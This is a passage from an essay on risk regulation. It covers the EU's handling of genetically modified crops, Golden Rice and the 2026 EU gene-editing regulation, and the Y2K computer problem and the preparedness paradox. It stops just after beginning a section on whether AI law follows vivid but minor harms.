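6. An approved crop gets a renewable ten-year licence. Companies must keep records of where it goes, and label food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient is modified.

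Developers in both Canada and the EU submit safety data for scientists to assess, but Canadian politicians do not vote on each plant. EU governments do, and they have almost always deadlocked, which leaves the European Commission to approve imports on its own.

Growing a modified crop in Europe is harder than importing one. Since 2015, governments have been able to ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without showing that the crop is harmful, and 17 countries quickly did so. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, mostly in Spain. Yet they feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported modified soya, and the meat, milk and eggs need no label saying so. This pattern makes little sense as a way to protect people who eat the food, but more as a way to protect farmland and wildlife.

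### The scares and the studies that followed

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through cattle feed made from the remains of other cattle and had nothing to do with gene technology. British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that the disease had probably infected people. It eventually killed 178 people in Britain. The first large shipments of genetically modified American soybeans reached Europe that autumn, when official assurances about food had little credibility.

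After BSE, Europeans had good reason to trust food regulators less. But that reason applied no more to modified soya than to any other new food or feed.

In May 1999, the entomologist John Losey and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that pollen from modified maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. The maize carried a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that made it produce a protein that kills certain insects. The researchers dusted the pollen onto milkweed, the only plant the caterpillars eat. Within four days, 44% of the caterpillars on those leaves had died, while all those on clean leaves or leaves with unmodified maize pollen survived. The experiment established a hazard, but it could not show how often caterpillars in the wild would eat that much pollen.

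In 2001, field researchers concluded that Bt maize posed a negligible risk to monarch populations. Most Bt maize pollen was not toxic enough to harm the caterpillars at the densities found on milkweed, and many caterpillars hatched before or after the maize shed its pollen. One older type did have dangerous pollen, but farmers grew it on less than 2% of American maize land and its makers were already withdrawing it.

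Another modified trait, tolerance of the weedkiller glyphosate, probably did monarchs much more harm. It let farmers spray whole fields, which killed the milkweed growing among the rows. The ecologists John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated in 2013 that the American Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010, and that the number of monarchs it produced fell by 81%. Other researchers attribute more of the decline to weather and deaths during migration. If Pleasants and Oberhauser are even partly right, the poisoning of caterpillars was an unrepresentative hazard, and the loss of milkweed deserved more of the attention.

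StarLink was a Bt maize that the EPA approved in 1998 for animal feed only, because its protein broke down slowly in digestion, as some allergens do. In September 2000 campaigners found traces of it in taco shells, and companies recalled some 300 products. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from 17 people who had reported reactions and found no sign of allergy to the protein, although the EPA's scientific advisers thought the test could not rule one out. Grain companies had still failed to keep feed maize out of human food, even though StarLink grew on less than 1% of the country's maize land.

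In September 2012, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published alarming photographs of rats with huge tumours. He and his colleagues had given 200 rats various combinations of modified maize and the weedkiller Roundup for two years. This strain of rat often develops tumours in old age whatever it eats, and with only ten males and ten females in each group, large differences can arise by chance. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 as inconclusive, without finding fraud, and another journal republished it the next year. In a later EU-funded trial, researchers fed the same maize to larger groups of rats for two years and found no harm.

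Kenya banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012, citing Séralini's study, and kept the ban until 2022. In 2013 the European Commission made 90-day rat-feeding trials compulsory for new modified crops, although EFSA thought them useful only when other data gave a reason for concern. The Commission had been preparing that rule before the study's photographs appeared, so they cannot have been its only cause.

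EU governments stopped approving new modified crops in October 1998, before the butterfly study, StarLink or Séralini's rats. Of these four scares, only BSE came early enough to have contributed to the halt. The later three may have added to an availability cascade, but they did not start it.

### The halt of 1998–2004

The halt began without a law, when national governments stopped voting for approvals. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU adopted such rules in 2003 and approved a modified sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

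The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel ruled that the general halt had caused "undue delay", and that bans in six European countries were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. The ruling therefore did not require the EU to change how it defined a GMO.

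### Safety, yields and the cost of waiting

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of about 900 studies. It found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The reviewers also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten much less. They found no differences they could attribute to the food. Comparing whole populations could miss a small effect, but together with the animal studies it makes a large effect very unlikely. The conclusion applies only to the crops on sale, and somebody could still develop a harmful crop by any method.

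The evidence on yields is more mixed. The agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops had raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger for insect-resistant crops and in poorer countries. The National Academies found no sign that the technology had made American yields grow any faster. Both findings can be true because a Bt plant saves the harvest that insects would otherwise have eaten, which is a lot on a farm with poor pest control but little on one that already sprays effectively.

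When restrictions on modified crops keep farmers spraying insecticide, they replace one risk with another. *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China* (Jin, Drabik and colleagues, 2019) estimates that delaying an insect-resistant rice cost $12 billion a year between 2009 and 2019, including the harm done by pesticides. The rice had passed its safety review in 2009, but China never allowed farmers to grow it. European farmers would gain much less from most existing modified crops, because they grow little cotton or soya and many of them have no serious problem with the insects that Bt maize kills.

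### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill young children, especially where poor families eat little besides rice. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer developed the crop in Zürich and Freiburg in the 1990s for farmers in poor countries. People who say that excessive caution kills now use it as their main example.

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated the cost of delay in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014). They used a real-options model, which treats approval as a decision that a government can postpone but not easily reverse. Waiting has some value because new information may arrive, so a careful government will approve a crop only when the expected benefits exceed the costs by a margin that grows with uncertainty.

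Wesseler and Zilberman calculated the benefit India gave up by not approving Golden Rice, then used it to work out how large the costs of approval would have had to seem for waiting to be rational. They came to at least $199 million a year for about a decade. Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that, over that period, India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to death and disability because of the delay.

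The $199 million is the lowest perceived cost that could justify the delay if the government weighed costs and benefits as the model assumes. It is not a measure of actual harm or of what opponents spent. A similar analysis of three other crops, *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found that under high uncertainty, perceived costs of about two-thirds of a dollar can offset a dollar of benefits. At that ratio, a government could rationally postpone a crop worth $300 million a year if it believed the costs were $200 million. Opponents can therefore win a delay by raising doubts shortly before a decision, without ever showing that the crop is harmful.

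The estimate of lost life also assumes that farmers could have grown a useful version of the rice from the early 2000s. According to *From disagreements to dialogue*, the first version contained only 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids (pigments that include beta-carotene) per gram. The Indian campaigner Vandana Shiva objected that an adult would have to eat over 2 kilograms a day to get enough vitamin A, a calculation repeated in *Genetically Modified Plants*. A second version, published in 2005, had up to 37 micrograms per gram, about 23 times as much, which answered most of that objection. The type later approved in the Philippines contains considerably less than that maximum.

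Breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that Asian farmers wanted to grow. The plant line they first chose yielded poorly in Philippine trials, and they had to start again with another. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue that these breeding problems, more than protest, kept the rice from farmers. They also note that vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without the rice, so other programmes can provide much of the same benefit.

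These replies could shrink the estimate considerably. If India's losses were spread evenly over ten years from 2002, and a good variety could not have reached farmers before 2008, the figure would fall by 60%, to about 560,000 years of healthy life. But regulation contributed to the delays in plant breeding, because regulators approve each insertion of the gene individually. Breeders therefore had to commit to one line early and repeat expensive tests when it failed.

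The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021, the first country to do so. The Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the permit on 17 April 2024, in a case brought by Greenpeace, farmers' groups and others. The court objected to the membership of the committee that had assessed the risks of a field trial in Isabela province. The law required the committee to include an elected local official, and the paperwork listed none when the developers applied in 2017. One member was an elected village councillor, but she was listed as president of a federation of rural clubs. The authorities added an official in 2019, two months after issuing the trial permit.

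The judges reasoned that an invalid trial permit made the commercial permit invalid too, and that they could not be lenient where people and the environment might be at risk. The requirement usefully gives local people a say, but the missing official had no bearing on whether the rice was safe. The court also cited conflicting scientific opinions, according to *Philippine court blocks GMO 'golden rice' production over safety fears* (2024), and ended its decision by invoking the precautionary principle. The science academy NAST PHL (2024) protested that the ruling needlessly delayed overdue innovations.

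The court modified its ruling that August but still barred commercial growing. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local varieties, appealed to the Supreme Court. The appeal was still undecided in December 2025, according to a US Department of Agriculture report described in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology, reports in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that despite the ruling, the Philippines approved a genetically modified rice with added iron and zinc for commercial growing in April 2026.

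### The case for European caution

European shoppers gave up very little by refusing modified food. The first modified crops mainly helped farmers by making weeds and insects easier to control, and food in Europe was already cheap and plentiful. A shopper who expects no benefit can sensibly refuse even a tiny risk. The same choice can do serious harm in a poorer country. In 2002, during a food shortage, Zambia refused modified maize offered as aid, citing health risks and the possible loss of exports to Europe.

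Some of the critics' warnings proved right. Farmers who planted glyphosate-tolerant crops year after year relied on one weedkiller, and resistant weeds spread across American farmland. The National Academies called this a major agricultural problem. The problem results from the trait and how farmers use it, so it is a reason for strict rules on weedkiller-tolerant plants made by any method.

Modified plants can also spread irreversibly. In 2003 a glyphosate-tolerant grass intended for golf courses escaped from test plots in Oregon, and it still grows wild there. Officials may never be able to remove a plant established along rivers and ditches, whereas they can withdraw a contaminated batch of food. But conventional plants can also be invasive, and a gene for making beta-carotene in rice grains gives a wild plant no obvious advantage.

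Many opponents worry more about corporate power than about safety. Four companies sell roughly half of the world's commercial seed, and patents let them control what farmers and other breeders do with it. Greenpeace presents its Philippine case partly as a defence of farmers' independence from foreign corporations. Safety rules are a poor remedy for this, because large companies can afford the tests most easily. An industry-commissioned survey in 2011 estimated the regulatory cost of a new modified trait at $35 million, which few small breeders or universities could pay.

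The argument from consumer choice does not depend on whether modified food is dangerous. People may want to avoid it for religious or political reasons, just as some buy free-range eggs. A label is enough to let them do so, without a ban on the crop.

### When every option carries a risk

Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle, that precautions create hazards of their own, applies to Golden Rice. Suppose a government must not permit any activity until somebody has proved it safe. This rule forbids the rice, since nobody can prove that it will never cause harm. But keeping the rice from farmers is also an act, and nobody can prove that it is safe for children who lack vitamin A, so the rule, applied consistently, forbids both choices.

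In practice, people who apply the precautionary principle rarely feel unable to decide, because the new technology's dangers are usually the ones they notice. Sunstein adds that people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and tend to think of nature as benign. Harm to one child from modified rice would make headlines around the world, whereas blindness from vitamin A deficiency draws less attention because it affects so many children.

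Supporters of the precautionary principle can fall back on a weaker version. The Rio Declaration, which governments signed in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Sunstein accepts this version but considers it close to a truism. It lets governments act on incomplete evidence without telling them which action to take.

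The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a stronger reply in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He proposes choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, some options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. The principle does give guidance under those conditions. European shoppers in 1998 arguably met the condition about gains, though it is doubtful that modified soya threatened them with anything catastrophic. Families short of vitamin A do not meet the condition about gains, because taking the risk could save a child's sight.

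Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and several co-authors argued in 2014 that genetically modified crops belong in a special class because a mistake could spread through the world's ecosystems and end in ruin. If a choice carried even a small chance of ruin each time, repeating it often enough would make ruin nearly certain. But they needed to show how a modified crop could cause global ruin when a conventional one could not. Planting a single variety over huge areas is dangerous whether it was genetically modified or conventionally bred.

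The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein by adding a consistency test, under which a precaution is unacceptable if the same version of the precautionary principle would also forbid it. This keeps the principle from contradicting itself, but it requires officials to study the harm done by a ban as carefully as the harm done by the crop. The Philippine judges did not apply such a test to their own order.

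### The correction of 2026

Gene editing made the weakness of the European definition much more obvious. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 directive's exemption for older methods of mutation did not cover plants made with newer methods, mostly developed since the directive. Breeders could still irradiate seeds, which changes DNA at random, but they needed full approval to make a precise edit to a single gene.

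The court was interpreting the law, and lawmakers could still change it. In 2021 the Commission concluded that the rules were unfit for some of these plants and could be disproportionate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) explains that laboratories cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one if their DNA is identical. Inspectors therefore could not reliably enforce the old rule.

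The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, covers plants made by targeted mutation or by adding genes from species that breeders could cross with the plant anyway. It divides them into two categories. Category 1 plants could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and they are exempt from GMO law once officials have verified their status. In this category, each targeted mutation may substitute or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the units of DNA, or delete any number of them. A plant may have no more than three such changes in any stretch that codes for a protein, and no more than 20 per set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so its limit is 120.

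All other plants covered by the regulation fall into category 2. They still need approval and labels, but developers may have to supply less data, and officials can waive monitoring after release. National governments can still ban their cultivation. Plants that carry genes from species they could not cross with remain under the old law.

| Plant | EU rules until July 2028 | EU rules afterwards |
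|---|---|---|
| Weedkiller-tolerant rape made with a mutation-causing chemical | Exempt from GMO law | Exempt from GMO law |
| The same rape made by gene editing | Full GMO approval | Category 2 |
| Wheat made resistant to mildew by deleting DNA | Full GMO approval | Category 1, if within the limits |
| Golden Rice, with genes from maize and a bacterium | Full GMO approval | Full GMO approval |

A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance is excluded from category 1, however small the edit. The regulation excludes herbicide tolerance because it could lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and insecticide production because it could harm pollinators. Both are sensible concerns about the traits, but the European Parliament and Council note that herbicide-tolerant crops can cause weed and spraying problems whatever the breeding method, and the regulation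 still does not apply to the chemically mutated rape in the first row.

Parliament's announcement, published by Europe Sun as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how they were made. This only partly regulates plants by their traits, because a count of altered nucleotides shows how closely a plant resembles the products of ordinary breeding, but a single change in the wrong place could make it toxic, and 100 changes might have no effect.

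Critics have a reasonable point, because food from category 1 plants needs no GMO label and officials verify the plant's category without assessing its risk. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, consider the criteria inadequate. Friends of the Earth Europe, in a statement published as EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), complains that the new plants will escape safety checks, tracing and labelling. That claim is too broad, since the rules keep all three for category 2 plants and require a label even on category 1 seed. Supporters of the rules can answer that conventionally bred plants also reach the market without a GMO risk assessment, and that food with a significantly changed composition must still pass a separate review for novel foods.

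The seed company KWS welcomes the law in *Genome editing* but regrets the two exclusions, because the excluded traits make farms elsewhere more productive. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that edited animals and microbes still have no simpler route to approval. The regulation does not ban patents, but developers must disclose the ones they know of, and the Commission will study how patents affect small breeders.

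According to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. By then 27 years will have passed since the directive and ten since the court's ruling. Europe can correct a rule of this kind, but it did so very slowly, partly because breeders and foreign farmers lost most from the old one and most European voters hardly noticed the harm.

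Lawmakers made the change when a new technique produced plants that inspectors could not identify and that European breeders wanted to sell. Evidence that the older modified crops were safe to eat had been available for years but had not led them to act. Lawmakers saw no need to revise the rules for plants with genes from unrelated species, so a European farmer who wanted to grow Golden Rice in 2028 would face much the same procedure as in 2003.

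## The year 2000 computer problem and how to judge prevention that worked

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing a computer fault that had so far done little damage. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people took this as evidence that the repairs had worked, and others as evidence that they had been unnecessary.

The fault came from storing years as two digits. Computer storage was very expensive in the 1960s, so programmers wrote 1965 as 65 and let the program assume the 19. Suppose a pension office calculates ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a woman born in 1935, its program gets 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999. A year later it gets 00 − 35 = −35. The program might crash, refuse her a pension, or ignore the minus sign and record her age as 35. A crash may do less harm than a plausible wrong answer, because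 somebody will notice the crash.

Programs that handled future dates began making errors years before 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, repeats a story that the British retailer Marks & Spencer rejected some tinned meat in the late 1980s because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. Two-digit years also caused errors with past dates. In 1992 a 104-year-old American received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her year of birth was recorded as "88".

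A programmer could usually repair a faulty line easily, by storing all four digits of the year or by telling the program to read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. Finding the faulty lines was harder. Most of the money went on searching for errors and testing the repairs, according to *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department report (Brown and Campbell, 1999). The railway company Union Pacific expected to need 200,000 working hours for 12 million lines of code.

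The fault was unusually easy to understand, since it involved only simple subtraction. Most people expected it to cause failures on a known date, which no government could postpone, whereas nobody knows the date of the next reactor accident. Engineers could even reproduce the failure in advance by setting a clock forward.

Working out where the fault mattered was much harder. Manufacturers had put cheap chips with clocks into pumps, traffic lights and other equipment, and nobody knew how many would fail or what would happen if they did. People pictured aircraft falling and lifts getting stuck, but the programs that relied most on dates handled payrolls and accounts.

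### What people feared and what they spent

The more serious forecasts included power cuts, failed water supplies and lost bank records. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, describes his estimates from July 1998 in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999). He put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at perhaps 5%, and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20%. The possibility of chaos had been one of his reasons for buying a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well.

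By the end of 1999, few people expected a disaster. In an Ipsos (1999) poll across 21 countries and territories that December, 8% of those with an opinion expected serious, widespread disruption and 51% expected little or no economic damage. Only 2% of Americans and 4% of Britons expected serious disruption, although their countries had done some of the most expensive repairs. Their confidence may have come from the repairs, but it makes public panic a poor explanation for the money still being spent.

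The economist John Quiggin, who had publicly doubted the danger before 2000, offers a better explanation in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He argues that managers would gain little by saving money but could be blamed if a system failed. A manager who repaired everything was safe whether or not the danger was real, because a quiet New Year could count as proof that the repairs had worked. Lawsuits added to the pressure, especially in the United States, because jurors could easily understand the fault and a company that had knowingly ignored it would have been hard to defend. If Quiggin is right, how easy the fault was to understand affected spending mainly through fear of blame.

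In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting companies that shared information about the year 2000 problem in good faith, and in 1999 it passed another to discourage frivolous lawsuits. It did not order every company to repair its computers. Financial regulators were stricter and acted against brokers who failed to report on their readiness.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collects several. Others come from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the United Nations, and from Robin Guenier, head of the British campaign body Taskforce 2000, in *Y2K aftermath*.

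| Area | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States | $134 billion | IDC, a research firm |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner, a research firm |
| Australia | A$12 billion | Australian government |
| United Kingdom | over £20 billion | Guenier |
| World, private sector only | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
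| World | $320 billion | IDC |
| World | $500 billion | a *Newsweek* journalist |
| World | nearly £400 billion (over $600 billion) | Guenier |

It was not obvious which spending to count. Many companies replaced old computers instead of repairing them, and some would soon have bought new ones anyway. The Australian figure may be too high, because the national government's programme cost only A$544 million, and Quiggin thinks it was more systematic than anyone else's. But even small institutions could face large bills. The Inter-American Development Bank, with fewer than 2,500 employees, spent $17 million, according to IDB's *Lessons of Y2K*.

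### How much a quiet New Year can prove

Successful prevention makes a danger look as if it had never been real, an effect called the preparedness paradox. If engineers repair every dangerous fault, the result looks much the same as if there had been none.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this limits the evidence. Suppose the fault was either serious enough to cause obvious trouble in most organisations that did not repair their systems, or never serious. The table gives the probability of a quiet New Year in each case.

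| | Organisation that made repairs | Organisation that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| If the fault was serious | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| If the fault was never serious | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When an organisation that made repairs has a quiet New Year, the evidence favours "never serious" by a ratio of

0.98 / 0.9 = 1.09.

Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now give "never serious" a probability of 52%, which is hardly a change. For an organisation that did nothing, the ratio is

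0.98 / 0.2 = 4.9,

and the probability rises to 83%. This is the same rule that an analyst would use after a reactor accident, applied here to an accident that did not happen.

Many quiet organisations provide more evidence than one. If ten organisations made repairs and their chances of trouble were independent, the ratio would be 1.09 to the tenth power, or about 2.3. Guenier defends the repairs but concedes that the threat might have been smaller than it seemed. Large software projects usually run late or miss something, and he found it hard to believe that every organisation had got this one right. Brown and Campbell had reported that 5–10% of repaired and thoroughly checked software was still defective in some way. If such defects had often been disastrous, there should have been some disasters.

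Organisations used the same suppliers, repair tools and advice, so their results were not independent. Those that did little to prepare are still the best place to look for evidence of whether preparation mattered.

### The countries and firms that did little

Italy is Quiggin's main example. Its official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern European countries and poorer ones did even less. That November, Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. None of these countries suffered serious failures. Schools and small businesses that had ignored the warnings also reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on the fault was wasted.

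Quiggin also uses the events of 1999 to estimate the risk in 2000. Companies were already making calculations about 2000, and many had begun their 2000 financial year. Gartner had predicted that 35% of all failures would happen during 1999, which would leave about twice as many for 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin argues that the best estimate of such failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

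This second argument is weaker. Failures had been common. An earlier U.S. Senate report cites a trade association's finding that about half of major American corporations had already had some disruption by March 1998. These failures were minor, but Brown and Campbell explain that early errors tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, which a business can do without for a while. A chip that just measured the time between two events might not fail until midnight on 31 December. By 1999 many companies had also repaired their most important systems. The calm was good evidence that accounting errors were manageable, but much weaker evidence about power stations.

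### Were the unprepared really unprepared?

Quiggin's critics reply that countries and firms that seemed to do nothing had more protection than he allows. That would matter a great deal to the calculation. Suppose that half of the organisations counted as unprepared had actually received repairs from somebody else. If the fault was serious, the chance that one of them would have a quiet New Year rises from 0.2 to

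(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55.

The ratio then falls from 4.9 to 1.8.

Software companies sent corrections, called patches, to customers around the world, and The Conversation argues that these protected people who had made no preparations of their own. This is plausible for standard software, but a patch could not repair a program that a bank had written for itself. Researchers could test this argument by using suppliers' records to compare customers who installed a patch with those who did not. The Senate Special Committee's list of failures includes a few such cases. Some shops that had not installed a free update to their payment software charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm that had skipped an update could not open its accounts. The patches evidently prevented real trouble, though these firms could probably have coped with it for a few days.

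Another reply is that countries with few computers had little to repair. The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to allow for this by indexing spending to the number of automated systems in each country. The index still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The Center argues that countries more dependent on computers had to spend proportionately more, but it would be surprising if each Swedish system needed 159 times as much work as a Bulgarian one. Quiggin considers it absurd to say that a country as computerised as Italy had little to repair. He adds that less advanced countries should have had more trouble, because they relied on older software. A better test would compare failures per thousand computers among countries with software of a similar age.

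Some countries also did more work than outsiders realised. The Senate Special Committee thinks it may have underestimated the repairs made in the last two months of 1999, although many organisations just set their clocks back. Dated invoices and records of software changes could show how much work these countries did. Late repairs were cheaper. In 1996, estimates for business software were $1 to $2 a line, but automated tools eventually cut the cost to a few cents. Union Pacific's 12 million lines would have cost $12 million to $24 million at the earlier price and $360,000 at three cents a line.

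Late repairs would explain why the low spenders had no disaster, but they would also mean that the early starters may have overpaid. However, latecomers had cheap tools only because others had started early, and they did not have to retest equipment that the early starters had already found to be safe.

The most surprising reply is that large companies helped with the repairs. Stuart Umpleby attended a conference in January 2000 at which managers of repair programmes tried to explain the lack of trouble. In *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, Umpleby (2001) reports that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities without anyone telling the government. When Italy's coordinator asked the utilities about the problem, they told him it had been fixed. In Russia and Ukraine, foreign organisations helped to repair essential equipment, and staff ran some power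 plants by hand.

These accounts are credible, but they come largely from people who ran the repairs and had reason to believe in them. The utilities' maintenance records would be better evidence, because they could show what was faulty and who repaired it. The explanation is also more plausible for Italian power stations than for schools, which multinational companies had no reason to help.

Organisations had little incentive to report their failures, so the records are incomplete. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to an official website, although reliable news services described incidents in many of them. Researchers therefore cannot count minor faults accurately, but the gaps matter much less for Quiggin's main argument, because no country could have hidden a long national power cut.

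### Faults that engineers found in testing

Tests avoid most of the preparedness paradox because they show what an unrepaired system would have done. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, so no one could enter or leave, and the time clocks needed to pay the workers failed.

The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, small computers that run machinery. Thomas quotes a report that about 10% of them used dates and that 4% of those had a fault. That comes to about three controllers. Kraft nevertheless considered every controller critical, because it could not sell food that a faulty machine might have undercooked, so it had to check them all to find the few that were dangerous.

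Other organisations found faults more often. The Ministry of Defence identified over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical. It reported that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). The report does not include the figure needed to judge the danger, which is how many of these faults would have stopped a system from doing its job.

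Anderson asked that question at Cambridge University, which has more than 150 departments, colleges and other institutions. The university had more at risk than a typical group of offices, because its laboratories ran particle accelerators and its medical staff treated patients. Staff patched or replaced some equipment, including alarms and laboratory counters, but Anderson concluded that none of the faults they found would have seriously affected the university's work, even if ignored until January. This is some of the best evidence for Quiggin's view, because Anderson had expected worse and published it before the New Year.

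Estimates of how many chips built into equipment would fail also fell sharply. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts predicted 2–3%. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. A failure often meant only that a machine printed the wrong date. The International Y2K Cooperation Center admits that people too rarely asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

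Organisations could have provided much more of this evidence by keeping a copy of their old software, running it on a separate computer with the date set forward, and publishing what broke. Anderson complained that many organisations had spent a fortune on the problem but refused to share their findings.

### Repairing everything or waiting for failures

People who argue about the year 2000 problem often merge three questions: whether the fault was real, whether critical systems needed repair, and whether repairing everything in advance was better than waiting to see what failed. The fault was certainly real. Many critical systems also needed repair, which Quiggin does not deny. In 2005 he proposed vigorous work on critical systems, and in *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, he still objects mainly to treating everything else the same way.

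The alternative, known as "fix on failure", was to leave a system alone and repair it if it broke. Its great advantage is that the failure shows engineers where the fault is, which saves the cost of a long search. Repairing a system in advance is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of failure multiplied by the resulting loss, including the cost of an emergency repair.

Britain's tax authority, the Inland Revenue, spent £30 million on repairs. The UK Government estimated that a failure of its main tax collection systems could have cost up to £300 million. If the repairs removed the danger completely, they were worth the money as long as the chance of failure without them was above 10%. For old software full of dates, a chance that high seems likely. Suppose instead that a small firm would have to pay £5,000 to check all its equipment, but only £1,000 to fix a broken invoicing program.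 The firm should wait, even if the program is certain to fail.

Experience supports waiting in cases like the small firm's. When terrorist bombs destroyed the computer systems of many London firms in the early 1990s, some banks lost access to their data for days, but Anderson knew of no firm that closed as a result. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which led the American effort, noted that companies fixed most of their earlier date failures without the public noticing.

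But fix on failure worked in January 2000 partly because others had not relied on it. Large organisations had already repaired their systems, and many had technicians standing by. If everyone had waited, thousands of companies might have needed the same programmers in the same week. Waiting is also a bad policy if a failure can injure people or destroy irreplaceable records. A court computer system in Bari, Italy, reportedly erased its data for 1999.

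Repairing software for the date change carried its own risks. A telephone company's update in Milwaukee introduced so many errors into the government listings that the company had to reprint them. A county in Florida sent 20,000 customers their utility bills a month late after a similar repair went wrong. These were small examples of substitute risk, and they count against changing software that would have caused no serious harm if left alone.

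So the evidence favours repairing critical systems and waiting for failures in most others, but it does not show what share of the money was wasted. IDC interviewed 10,000 companies and estimated that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*. That is 21–24% of IDC's estimate of world spending, far less than Quiggin's "most". But IDC used Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam to judge what would have happened with less preparation, so its estimate depends on the same disputed comparison with countries that did little.

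Some spending that looks wasteful now was reasonable at the time. Managers in 1998 did not have the reassuring chip tests of late 1999, and could not wait for them because the deadline was fixed. Quiggin has a stronger case against projects that continued unchanged as the evidence improved. Guenier, who thought the repairs necessary, knew of no major organisation that had scaled its project down as it learned more.

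### Neither a hoax nor a proven triumph

People who believe the problem was a hoax learn to distrust experts whenever a predicted disaster fails to happen. The Conversation reports that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists cite the year 2000 problem to encourage this distrust. But prevention is meant to stop disasters, so by this standard the most successful programmes would look the most fraudulent. The historian Zachary Loeb objects in Newsday that experts found a real problem and people in power listened to them. The faults found in testing support his claim that the problem was real, but they do not show that every repair was necessary.

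Officials who declared a triumph made the opposite mistake. The UK Government wrote that "the hard work and money invested paid off", and the Senate committee judged the spending necessary. A government that had spent twice as much could have made the same claim if the day had passed just as quietly. Australia's 17-page official report on its programme contained no attempt to compare costs with benefits, according to Quiggin.

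Guenier compares the repairs to fire insurance, which is not a waste of money just because the house never burns down. That is a good answer to people who call the problem a hoax, but a homeowner can still pay too much for insurance or insure things that do not need it. One department at Cambridge tried to use the preparations to get a new microwave oven for its staffroom. The old oven would almost certainly have worked on 1 January, so a new one working that day would not have shown that the replacement was needed.

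## Whether AI law follows vivid but minor harms

Lawmakers cannot test in advance how much harm a country's use of artificial intelligence (AI) will do, the way engineers tested the year 2000 fault by setting computer clocks forward. They depend instead on reports of what has already gone wrong, and most of those reports come from the news. Critics suspect that this leads to laws about harms that are easy to picture, such as fake videos and disturbing chatbots, while larger dangers go unregulated.

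### How a harm gets into the record

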